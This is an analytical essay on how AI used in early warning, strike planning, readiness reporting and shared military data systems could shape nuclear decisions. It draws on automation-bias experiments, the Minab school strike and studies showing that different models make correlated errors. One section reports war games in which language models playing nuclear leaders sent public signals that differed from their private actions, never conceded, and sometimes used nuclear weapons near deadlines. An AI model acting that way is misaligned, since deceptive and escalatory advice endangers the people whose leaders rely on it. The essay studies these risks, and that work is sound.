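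The low rating is harder to defend once predictions affect reports of which weapons are available. Saltini and colleagues note that software already automates some of that reporting, and Cotton said AI could help him understand "the status of my forces."

Suppose that during a crisis, a model wrongly flags 100 of the 400 missiles as having a failed component. An automated report removes those missiles from the available force, planners drop the options that need them, and the president chooses from a shorter list. The opposite error would leave the president counting on missiles that don't work. Technicians could correct either mistake, but they can't inspect 100 silos in ten minutes. Using AI for logistics therefore seems low risk as long as a person confirms a prediction before it changes the force's reported readiness.

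The workshop summary also lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses, which is odd because early warning leaves the least time for checking. Participants were probably thinking of the old rule-based software, because they saw more risk when they considered generative AI, which produces new text or images. They also knew of no official US guidance or metrics for comparing proposals, so these ratings are untested expert opinions.

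### How far is each tool from the president?

The table gives a rough count of the people or groups who would handle a tool's output before the president hears about it. The count is based on the ordinary procedure for a warning or a new plan, and the real number could differ.

| Tool | Who handles the output | Steps before the president | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based launch detection | Warning staff, the NORAD commander, advisers on the emergency call | 3 | Fielded |
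| Machine-learning filter for false tracks | The same people | 3 | In development in 2024 |
| Software to fuse threat data | Operators or other machines, then whoever receives their reports | Unknown | Proposed |
| Image and language analysis | Intelligence analysts, military staffs, senior advisers | About 3 | Fielded in conventional operations; nuclear use unclear |
| Strike planning | Planners, reviewers, the STRATCOM commander | 3 | Decision-support tools in development in 2024 |
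| Message routing | Communications staff | None; it follows the order | Proposed |
| Network defense | Cybersecurity staff | Indirect; it protects the channels | Work under way |
| Minuteman data agent | Maintenance staff, unit commanders, STRATCOM staff, the STRATCOM commander | About 4 | Proposed |

More steps don't necessarily make the process safer, because four people who pass on the same number without checking it provide less protection than one person who checks it. People can also skip steps, either because a surprise attack leaves too little time or because automatic reports mean they no longer have to ask about readiness.

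### Is nuclear AI a Pentagon priority?

Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that the integration of AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Neuman had sounded much more urgent the year before, warning that the United States would lose if it did not consider AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

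Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has begun, based partly on AI companies' work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI agreed to let researchers with security clearances at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia test its reasoning models. Anthropic worked with the government to evaluate the performance and risks of one of its Claude models in the nuclear domain. This work is weak evidence about NC3 because the projects are research and the laboratories don't warn the president of attacks or transmit launch orders.

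The change in official language is better evidence of interest in AI than of its use. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, while STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress promised to use it to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". But installing AI in NC3 is much harder than endorsing it, because the system can never be switched off. Workshop participants with government experience also described NC3 as risk-averse.

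Scharre and Depp are therefore probably right about dedicated nuclear systems. But they also say the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on areas that include upstream functions such as planning and intelligence analysis. AI in those areas could affect a nuclear decision even if there is no nuclear AI program.

### China, Russia, Britain and France

The evidence on other countries is much weaker, and most of it concerns what they have promised or what they might want.

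China's 2024 pledge of human control does not show which tools its military has adopted. Saltini and colleagues infer that China can introduce new technology quickly because its NC3 system is simpler and has less Cold War hardware to replace.

Participants in the 2025 workshop, who included two academic specialists on China, suggested that China might use AI to predict where US sensors will look and hide its mobile missile launchers better, because American AI that finds the launchers in images could threaten its ability to retaliate. The participants thought China was moving toward "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralized command, though they had little public information to go on. They also wondered whether President Xi, who has concentrated power in his own hands, would trust a machine's judgment. They said each country assumes the other is pursuing nuclear AI to its disadvantage.

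Russia needs to modernize its Cold War system, which gives it opportunities to add AI but doesn't show that it has done so. It probably also has many of the same problems with old equipment as the United States. Perimeter is evidence of a past willingness to automate retaliation, but it doesn't show that Russia uses machine learning in warning or planning today.

The British and French pledge of 2022 leaves open whether either country uses AI in upstream functions. Britain hosts one of the large radars in the American warning network, so a US software upgrade could plausibly affect British warning too. This is also an inference.

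### What open sources cannot settle

The central US warning network, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, uses what Saltini and colleagues call "automated threat assessment algorithms". The term could mean written rules, a trained model or both. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was unclear from public reporting in 2025 whether any part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) used generative AI.

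A list of procurement notices can exaggerate how much AI the military has, because many proposed systems never work well enough to enter service. It can also leave out the most important uses, because secret programs may never appear in a public notice.

Outsiders also don't know which signals the warning software discards or how often officers overrule it. Without that information, they can't tell whether the people listed in the table are checking the software's output or just passing it along.

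## How can AI shape a decision it is not allowed to make?

AI in the upstream functions can change which information reaches the president and in what form. It can also affect how much time people have to judge that information and how well they could judge it without help.

### What the president hears

Missile-warning software can shape an officer's decision by raising a false alert or by failing to flag a real missile. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's bad guidance, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Both are forms of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. Requiring human approval helps mainly with errors of commission, because the officer can reject a false alert but has nothing to review when the software misses a missile.

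An alert also has to label what was detected. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a real threat. "Missile launch" and "missile attack" are very different messages to give a president, even if they describe the same heat signature.

The label may come with a confidence score, which is easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program examines 10,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in every thousand for an attack. It classifies 99.9 percent of harmless events correctly but still raises ten false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once a century and the program always catches it, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. An officer who knows that the program is "99.9 percent accurate" might wrongly conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real.

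AI can also shape a decision by drafting the options. People tend to stay close to the first suggestion they see, which psychologists call anchoring. They also tend to treat the information in front of them as complete. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, use both habits to explain why officers might go along with a machine's list of targets. The same habits could affect a list of nuclear options. If software drafts three strikes of different sizes, the president may spend the available minutes comparing sizes and give little thought to waiting. The president can ask for other options, but would have to think of them first.

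### How better filtering can weaken the human check

AI could make the human check worse and still reduce the number of mistakes. The following example uses invented numbers.

The number of errors is the number of false alarms officers see multiplied by the share they endorse as real. In a hypothetical example, an old warning system raises 100 false alarms and officers endorse 10 percent of them, which gives 10 errors. The military then adds AI that removes many false alarms before officers see them. Officers come to trust the alarms that remain and endorse 60 percent of the false ones.

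| System | False alarms that reach officers | Share endorsed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| AI that filters well | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| AI that filters less well | 33 | 60% | About 20 |

The good filter cuts errors by 40 percent, while the weaker one removes two-thirds of the false alarms but still doubles errors. The break-even point is about 17 remaining false alarms, so the AI has to remove more than 83 percent of the original ones to offset the officers' greater trust. A person makes the decision in all three systems, so a pledge of human control does not distinguish between them.

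This is a real argument for AI in early warning, because a government that refused the good filter to keep its officers skeptical would be choosing 10 errors over 6. But the filter leaves the country more dependent on the software. Officers used to stop nine out of ten false alarms that reached them, and now they stop four out of ten. If a software update or an unusual event disabled the filter and 100 false alarms got through, officers who kept their new habits would endorse 60.

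However, a higher endorsement rate doesn't prove that officers have become careless. Suppose officers would reject 90 of 100 false alarms and endorse the other 10. If the AI removes exactly those 90 and officers still endorse the remaining 10, their endorsement rate rises from 10 to 100 percent, even though their judgment hasn't changed and they still make 10 errors. To find out whether the AI makes people more trusting, researchers have to show people the same cases with and without its advice.

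The example also leaves out real attacks that the filter might dismiss. An endorsed false alarm does not automatically lead to a launch, since other people would still have to believe it.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

In a classic aviation experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events it did not flag, and sometimes followed its recommendations even when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted them.

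*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a more recent experiment on a task closer to military decisions. The preregistered experiment included 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing.

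Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they have learned its limits.

Describing the algorithm as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points. These figures include good changes as well as bad ones, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are close to guessing have a decent reason to take outside advice.

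Officers might behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

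| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to the AI's correct answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues accounted for practice scores, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but they can't prove this, because the cadets chose a military career, differ from the public in other ways, and were surveyed three years apart from them. It is still encouraging that future officers weren't especially gullible.

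The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. This difference is sensible if the description is accurate. It also means that whoever certifies a warning system has some influence over how often officers accept its alerts.

There are two reasons to expect more reliance on AI in a real command center than in these experiments. First, the advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, and a warning system with that error rate would never enter service. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. People might therefore be least careful when using a very good system. Second, the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because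 participants never had to notice something the AI had missed.

Neither experiment tested advice from a language model. Participants received a simple identification, friend or enemy, which they could compare with a picture. A language model could give an officer several paragraphs of plausible reasoning about an enemy's intentions, and the officer would have no picture to compare it with. Bad advice might then be more persuasive, though the written reasoning might also expose a mistake that a score alone would hide.

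### Ignoring good advice

People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. A pledge to keep a human in control does not protect against this kind of error, because the human introduces it.

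Kahn and colleagues conclude from the figures of about 45 percent in the table that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance in both of their groups. Those figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The reported total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who keeps an answer that the AI has just confirmed is not rejecting advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

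The cadets' stated opinions are better evidence of skepticism. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points. But the cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's possible benefits, so their skepticism doesn't look like general hostility to the technology.

In nuclear warning, the harm from distrusting AI depends on its advice. An officer who ignores a correct message that an alarm is false might help start a war, while one who ignores a correct message that an attack is real might lose the president several minutes, or the chance to respond before the missiles land. Telling officers to be more skeptical of AI would help protect them from false alarms, but it would also make them more likely to ignore a correct message that an alarm is false.

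### Does faster software leave more time to think?

Amoroso and colleagues doubt the usual argument for AI in early warning, that it gives the president more time, because somebody still has to check the result. Even a system with an excellent record will occasionally be wrong, and an officer can't tell from its average accuracy whether a particular result is wrong. Machine-learning systems can make strange mistakes that a person would easily avoid, and they often can't show their reasoning in a form that an officer can follow quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI interprets a signal in one minute instead of four. If officers then need five minutes to check its answer instead of one, the president loses a minute.

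The argument is right about the tradeoff, but it doesn't show that AI always loses time. Officers already have to confirm the output of rule-based programs, so only the *additional* checking reduces the time AI saves. A tool that identified a broken sensor might shorten the check. But a military can always get the full time saving by not checking, and in a ten-minute crisis that will be very tempting.

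Software can also create time pressure where there was none. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press reports about the Israeli military's use of AI to suggest bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that the military had gone from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day. They said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike.

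Kahn and colleagues dispute these claims. They think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the results reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, people set the pace of review or the confidence threshold. A commander who gets a hundred suggestions a day can hire more reviewers, accept a backlog or, most easily, ask for quicker reviews.

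Individual officers may also have an incentive to defer to the system. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who wrongly overrides a system will take the blame personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. A general who told the president to disregard a computerized warning of an attack would take an enormous personal risk, whereas passing the warning on would at least follow procedure.

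### Losing the skill to disagree

Officers who look at ambiguous signals every week learn to recognize sunlight, satellite debris and faulty sensors. If software removes those signals before anyone sees them, the officers get less practice. They may then be least prepared when the software fails and their judgment matters most. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to make this kind of judgment in 1983, when he decided that his computer's warning of American missiles was false.

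Survey experiments can't show whether officers lose skill in this way. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and skills would fade over months or years. The experiments' evidence on whether skill affects reliance is mixed. In the nine-country study, people who did better in the practice rounds were slightly less likely to change their answers after advice. In the comparison with the cadets, practice scores did not significantly predict who would follow the AI when it was wrong.

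The worry is still plausible, particularly for nuclear warning, because people can't practice on real attacks and false alarms are the closest substitute. A filter that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms would also remove nine-tenths of that practice, unless the military replaced it with exercises. The president's advisers could still reject the software's assessment, but they would be less able to tell when they should.

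### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some researchers have studied the advice itself by putting language models into war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The developers have since replaced all three models.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given only descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity. Payne also added random accidents that made a model's action more aggressive than the one it had chosen, and only that model was told about the accident.

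The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made concessions or withdrew. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Payne found little sign of a nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons that many scholars see in human leaders, although full strategic nuclear attacks were rare.

Deadlines made a big difference to how the models played. Claude won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games and won three-quarters of those with a limit. One model played passively without a deadline but would use strategic nuclear weapons if it was about to lose when the deadline came. If a model that helped draft options were similarly sensitive to deadlines, a staff officer could change its suggestions just by mentioning how many minutes were left.

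Payne summarizes two earlier studies with broadly similar findings. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed it.

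Payne's experiment did not test whether AI advice would make a president more aggressive. The models played the leaders themselves, in a game they could win, and no human decided whether to take their advice. A president might find a model's aggressive suggestion absurd and become more cautious, or a staff officer might delete it before the briefing. To measure the influence of such advice, researchers would need to put people in the same crisis with and without it and compare their decisions.

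The simulations are more useful as a warning about options missing from the list. A planning tool based on a model that never suggests concessions might produce a hundred plans without including the one a cautious president would want.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three people. The Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and recommends what to shoot at. It relied on rules written by engineers, so the accidents show that automated systems can mislead their operators even without modern AI.

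Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system for identifying friendly aircraft. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in a decision aid. Crews normally left the system on its automated settings, an organizational habit that made the error worse.

This makes the accidents hard to classify as either machine error or human error. People had designed the classification rules and settled on the normal way of operating the battery before a crew had to judge a particular aircraft, and those choices made one answer much easier to give than the other. A nuclear warning officer would have more layers of review above them than a Patriot crew, but could be given a misleading label in the same way.

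### AI targeting in the Iran war

The US military has since used AI to choose targets on a much larger scale. In the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that combines intelligence from many sources and displays it to commanders. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that users can validate the labels AI attaches to objects. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

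That is one target every 86 seconds, although different teams could have reviewed targets at the same time. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an Army unit with 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000.

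CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous. This may be true if the software mainly saves people from copying data between systems. But a smaller staff working faster has fewer chances to notice errors in the data.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed and has identified 123 of them as children. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing US military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake.

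The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes what officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed walls between the school and the military area, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed this, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder reports that the military missed an analyst's note about the school because its systems were not connected.

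The evidence on AI's role is less clear. In March, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism, investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, while officials called the strike "human error". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans. By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, the wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

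These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the database, and people may then have relied too much on software that used it. But the Pentagon had not released the full investigation by late September, although a group of senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The public evidence doesn't establish whether AI proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list or only displayed a target that officers had already entered. It also doesn't show whether a slower review would have caught the mistake.

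Other changes might explain the failure at least as well. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Lawfare argues that the strike looks like the kind of mistake the previous administration's civilian-protection program was working to prevent. That program included instructions to use AI to reduce the risk to civilians. Some targeting experts also think an automated comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for a person to review.

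Experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Their conclusion is about US responsibility, which doesn't depend on how much of the work its software did.

Nuclear planners also work from databases of targets. An outdated entry could pass through planning software into a list of options, where it might appear as one of several hundred "military facilities". Lawyers and officers could approve the plan without looking at recent images of every site. The president would then see only the finished option, and would be even less likely to notice a school among the targets than the people who approved the strike on Minab.

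## How does shared infrastructure weaken the separation?

Even if a government kept AI out of every computer in its nuclear command system, AI could still affect what those computers show, because militaries use many of the same satellites, networks, databases and programs for nuclear and conventional tasks. If engineers add AI to one of these for a conventional purpose, its output may also reach the officers who assess nuclear attacks, even though nobody decided to put AI into nuclear command.

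Shared infrastructure can also undermine dual phenomenology, because agreement between two kinds of sensor is much weaker evidence if the same program has processed the data from both.

### Satellites with two jobs

Strategists call the mixing of nuclear and conventional military systems *entanglement*. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) apply the term broadly in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, for example to missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. The form that matters most here is the dual-use command system. The United States acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars warn of nuclear strikes and also trigger defenses against conventional missiles. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space. China has revealed less about its system, which may also have dual-use parts.

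Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, writes that American nuclear command increasingly relies on dual-use assets, and that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left it with fewer backups. China, Russia and the United States are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on each other's command systems. Acton worries about "incidental attacks", in which a country damages an enemy's nuclear command system while trying to win a conventional battle.

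If China disabled American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past US defenses, US leaders might wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Acton and his colleagues call this misinterpreted warning. Even if US leaders didn't make that mistake, they might fear losing the ability to limit the damage from a later nuclear attack, and feel that they had to act while they still could. Russia or China could make similar mistakes after an American strike on their radars.

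Acton writes about missiles, anti-satellite weapons and hacking, but his argument extends to AI. If the Pentagon used a trained model to help its warning satellites follow conventional missiles, an enemy would have an ordinary military reason to hack the model or feed it misleading data. A successful attack would also damage nuclear warning. The United States might then struggle to tell the enemy's intent, since code that only collects intelligence can look like code meant to cause damage. Lieutenant General Michael Lutton, deputy commander of U.S. Strategic Command, has pointed to this "potential ambiguity" in cyberattacks.

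Separating the systems would be expensive, and some governments may not want to. Acton and colleagues note that China might keep its nuclear and conventional forces mixed because mixing them discourages the United States from attacking the conventional ones.

### Joint command and Golden Dome

The Pentagon is trying to connect more of its systems. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is its concept for linking the sensors of all the military services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). It is now called CJADC2, with "Combined" added to include allies and partners.

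The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) lists integrating nuclear command, control and communications as the fourth of its five lines of effort. It describes this integration in one sentence, with the qualifier "where appropriate". Breaking Defense (2022) observed that the document said "next to nothing" about how this would happen, which is unsurprising given how secret the nuclear systems are.

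Under the rest of the strategy, integration could bring AI with it. The Pentagon wants a "data fabric", a common environment in which people and programs across the military can find and exchange data. Machines would extract and process information directly from the sensors, and AI would help interpret it so that commanders could decide faster. The plan is sensible for conventional war, where useful data often sits in a system that the person who needs it can't open. But its purpose is to move information across organizational lines, which makes it awkward for anyone who wants to keep AI out of nuclear command.

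Suppose a model in the data fabric labels an object "ballistic missile" and stores the label in a shared database. A nuclear warning program made entirely of hand-written rules could then read the label as an ordinary input. An inspector who read every line of that program would find no AI in it. The label might also stay in the database after people had forgotten that a model produced it.

Software updates can also weaken the separation. If one program cleans up radar data for both missile defense and nuclear warning, replacing its written rules with a trained model would change the data both systems receive. Shared networks can also spread problems between systems that exchange no useful data, as operators of nuclear power plants have found.

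It isn't clear how far the Pentagon has got with nuclear integration. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress. If the Pentagon lacked a good way to measure the program as a whole, outsiders can hardly judge progress on the nuclear part.

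Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, raises the same problem more directly. STRATCOM says it is integrating Golden Dome into its posture. In remarks published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, General Gregory Guillot said that the sensing, data fusion and command networks needed to defend the homeland would also help US forces elsewhere. Guillot also commands NORAD, and he would be unlikely to ignore Golden Dome's data when assessing a possible attack on North America.

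Missile defense can tolerate more false alarms than nuclear warning, though both use the same data. A missile defense crew wastes an interceptor if it fires at a false track but could lose a city if it ignores a real warhead, so designers have a strong reason to make the model sensitive. In nuclear warning, a false track could contribute to a mistaken launch. Engineers could set a separate alarm threshold for each use, but only if they know that both groups rely on the model.

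### What are two alarms worth?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the sensors are independent. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at any check is one in a million. Each of two sensors detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks when there is no attack.

In 100 million checks, about 100 would coincide with a real attack, and one sensor would catch 99 of these. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so the probability of an attack when it raises an alarm is 99 out of 10,099, or about 1 percent.

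A second sensor helps greatly if it is independent of the first. Both sensors detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. Each of the first sensor's 10,000 false alarms has a one in 10,000 chance of coinciding with one from the second, so they give a false alarm together only once. When both sensors give an alarm, the probability of an attack is therefore 98 out of 99, or about 99 percent.

Suppose the military then passes both data streams through one AI layer, which sometimes makes the same mistake with both. If 10 percent of the first sensor's false alarms are now matched by a false alarm from the second, there are 1,000 false double alarms instead of one. The probability of an attack after two alarms is now 98 out of 1,098, or about 9 percent, but the officer still sees two sensors in agreement.

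| How often the second false alarm follows the first | False double alarms in 100 million checks | Chance of an attack after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 1 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 500 | 16% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3% |

If a false alarm in one sensor is accompanied by a false alarm in the other even 1 percent of the time, the chance that an attack is real when both report it falls from near certainty to about 50 percent. The shared part doesn't have to be AI. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in computers rather than sensors. Shared parts can also hide real attacks. Two independent sensors that each miss 1 attack in 100 would both miss the same attack once in 10,000 times. If the second sensor missed 10 percent of the attacks that the first one missed, both would miss once in 1,000 times.

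The result depends heavily on the starting probability. In a severe crisis, leaders might think the chance of an attack is one in a thousand rather than one in a million. Two alarms with a 10 percent link would then put the probability of an attack at about 99 percent, so the link would matter much less. But leaders would judge the danger partly from intelligence reports. If the same AI had helped write those reports, one error could make an attack look likely in advance and then appear to confirm it.

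### The beta factor

Safety engineers have a standard way to describe this problem. A *common-cause failure* is one in which a single fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent safeguards together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides the failure rate of one safeguard, or "channel", into two parts:

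λ = λ(i) + λ(c), and β = λ(c) / λ

Here λ is the channel's total failure rate, λ(i) is the rate of failures that affect it alone, and λ(c) is the rate of failures from a shared cause. The beta factor, β, is the share of the channel's failures that come from a shared cause, or equivalently the probability that a given failure of that channel is a common-cause failure.

If a "failure" is a false alarm, the 10 percent link in the example corresponds to a β of about 10 percent. Three alarms from independent sensors would make an attack almost certain. But the model assumes that a shared cause makes every channel fail, so if all three sensors used the same AI layer with a β of 10 percent, the third alarm would leave the probability of an attack at about 9 percent.

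Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several channels to it. In the example, a bad software update could be the root cause, and using the same software would be the coupling factor. Better AI can reduce root causes, but sharing it across channels adds a coupling factor.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist that produces values from 1 to 10 percent for sensors, so the example's 10 percent is at the top of that range. For the units that process sensor signals, which are more like the AI layer, the range is 0.5 to 5 percent. The probability of an attack after two alarms would then be 66 percent at the low end of that range and 16 percent at the high end. Another checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, allows values from 0.1 to 30 percent, and the worst score for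 separation adds almost 5 percentage points by itself.

These ranges are only a rough guide. Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that the standard's scores seem arbitrary, and both checklists predate today's AI models. Still, the ranges suggest that engineers shouldn't assume β is zero, even in equipment designed to be redundant.

### Programs that fail together

Perhaps different teams could write separate programs for the two sensors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in an experiment published in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* explains that engineers had proposed running several independently written versions of a program and accepting the majority's answer. This is much more reliable than a single version if the versions fail independently.

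Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, while the experiment's statistics imply that this would have happened in only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

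Copying doesn't seem to explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined early on all involved both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees.

Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small program, and they concluded only that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. They did not conclude that multiple versions were useless.

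Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The study used the same specification and accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

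### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Fujimoto and Benz note that defense contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, and they expect such models to be added to existing military tools. One model could therefore summarize reports for an intelligence agency, draft options for planners and prepare notes for a White House adviser. The president might hear three people agree without realizing that they had all relied on the same model.

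Even if each office uses a different model, the models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

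Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for a military to find several excellent models with different weaknesses.

Later studies found the same pattern in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average errors of 15 small models on estimation questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

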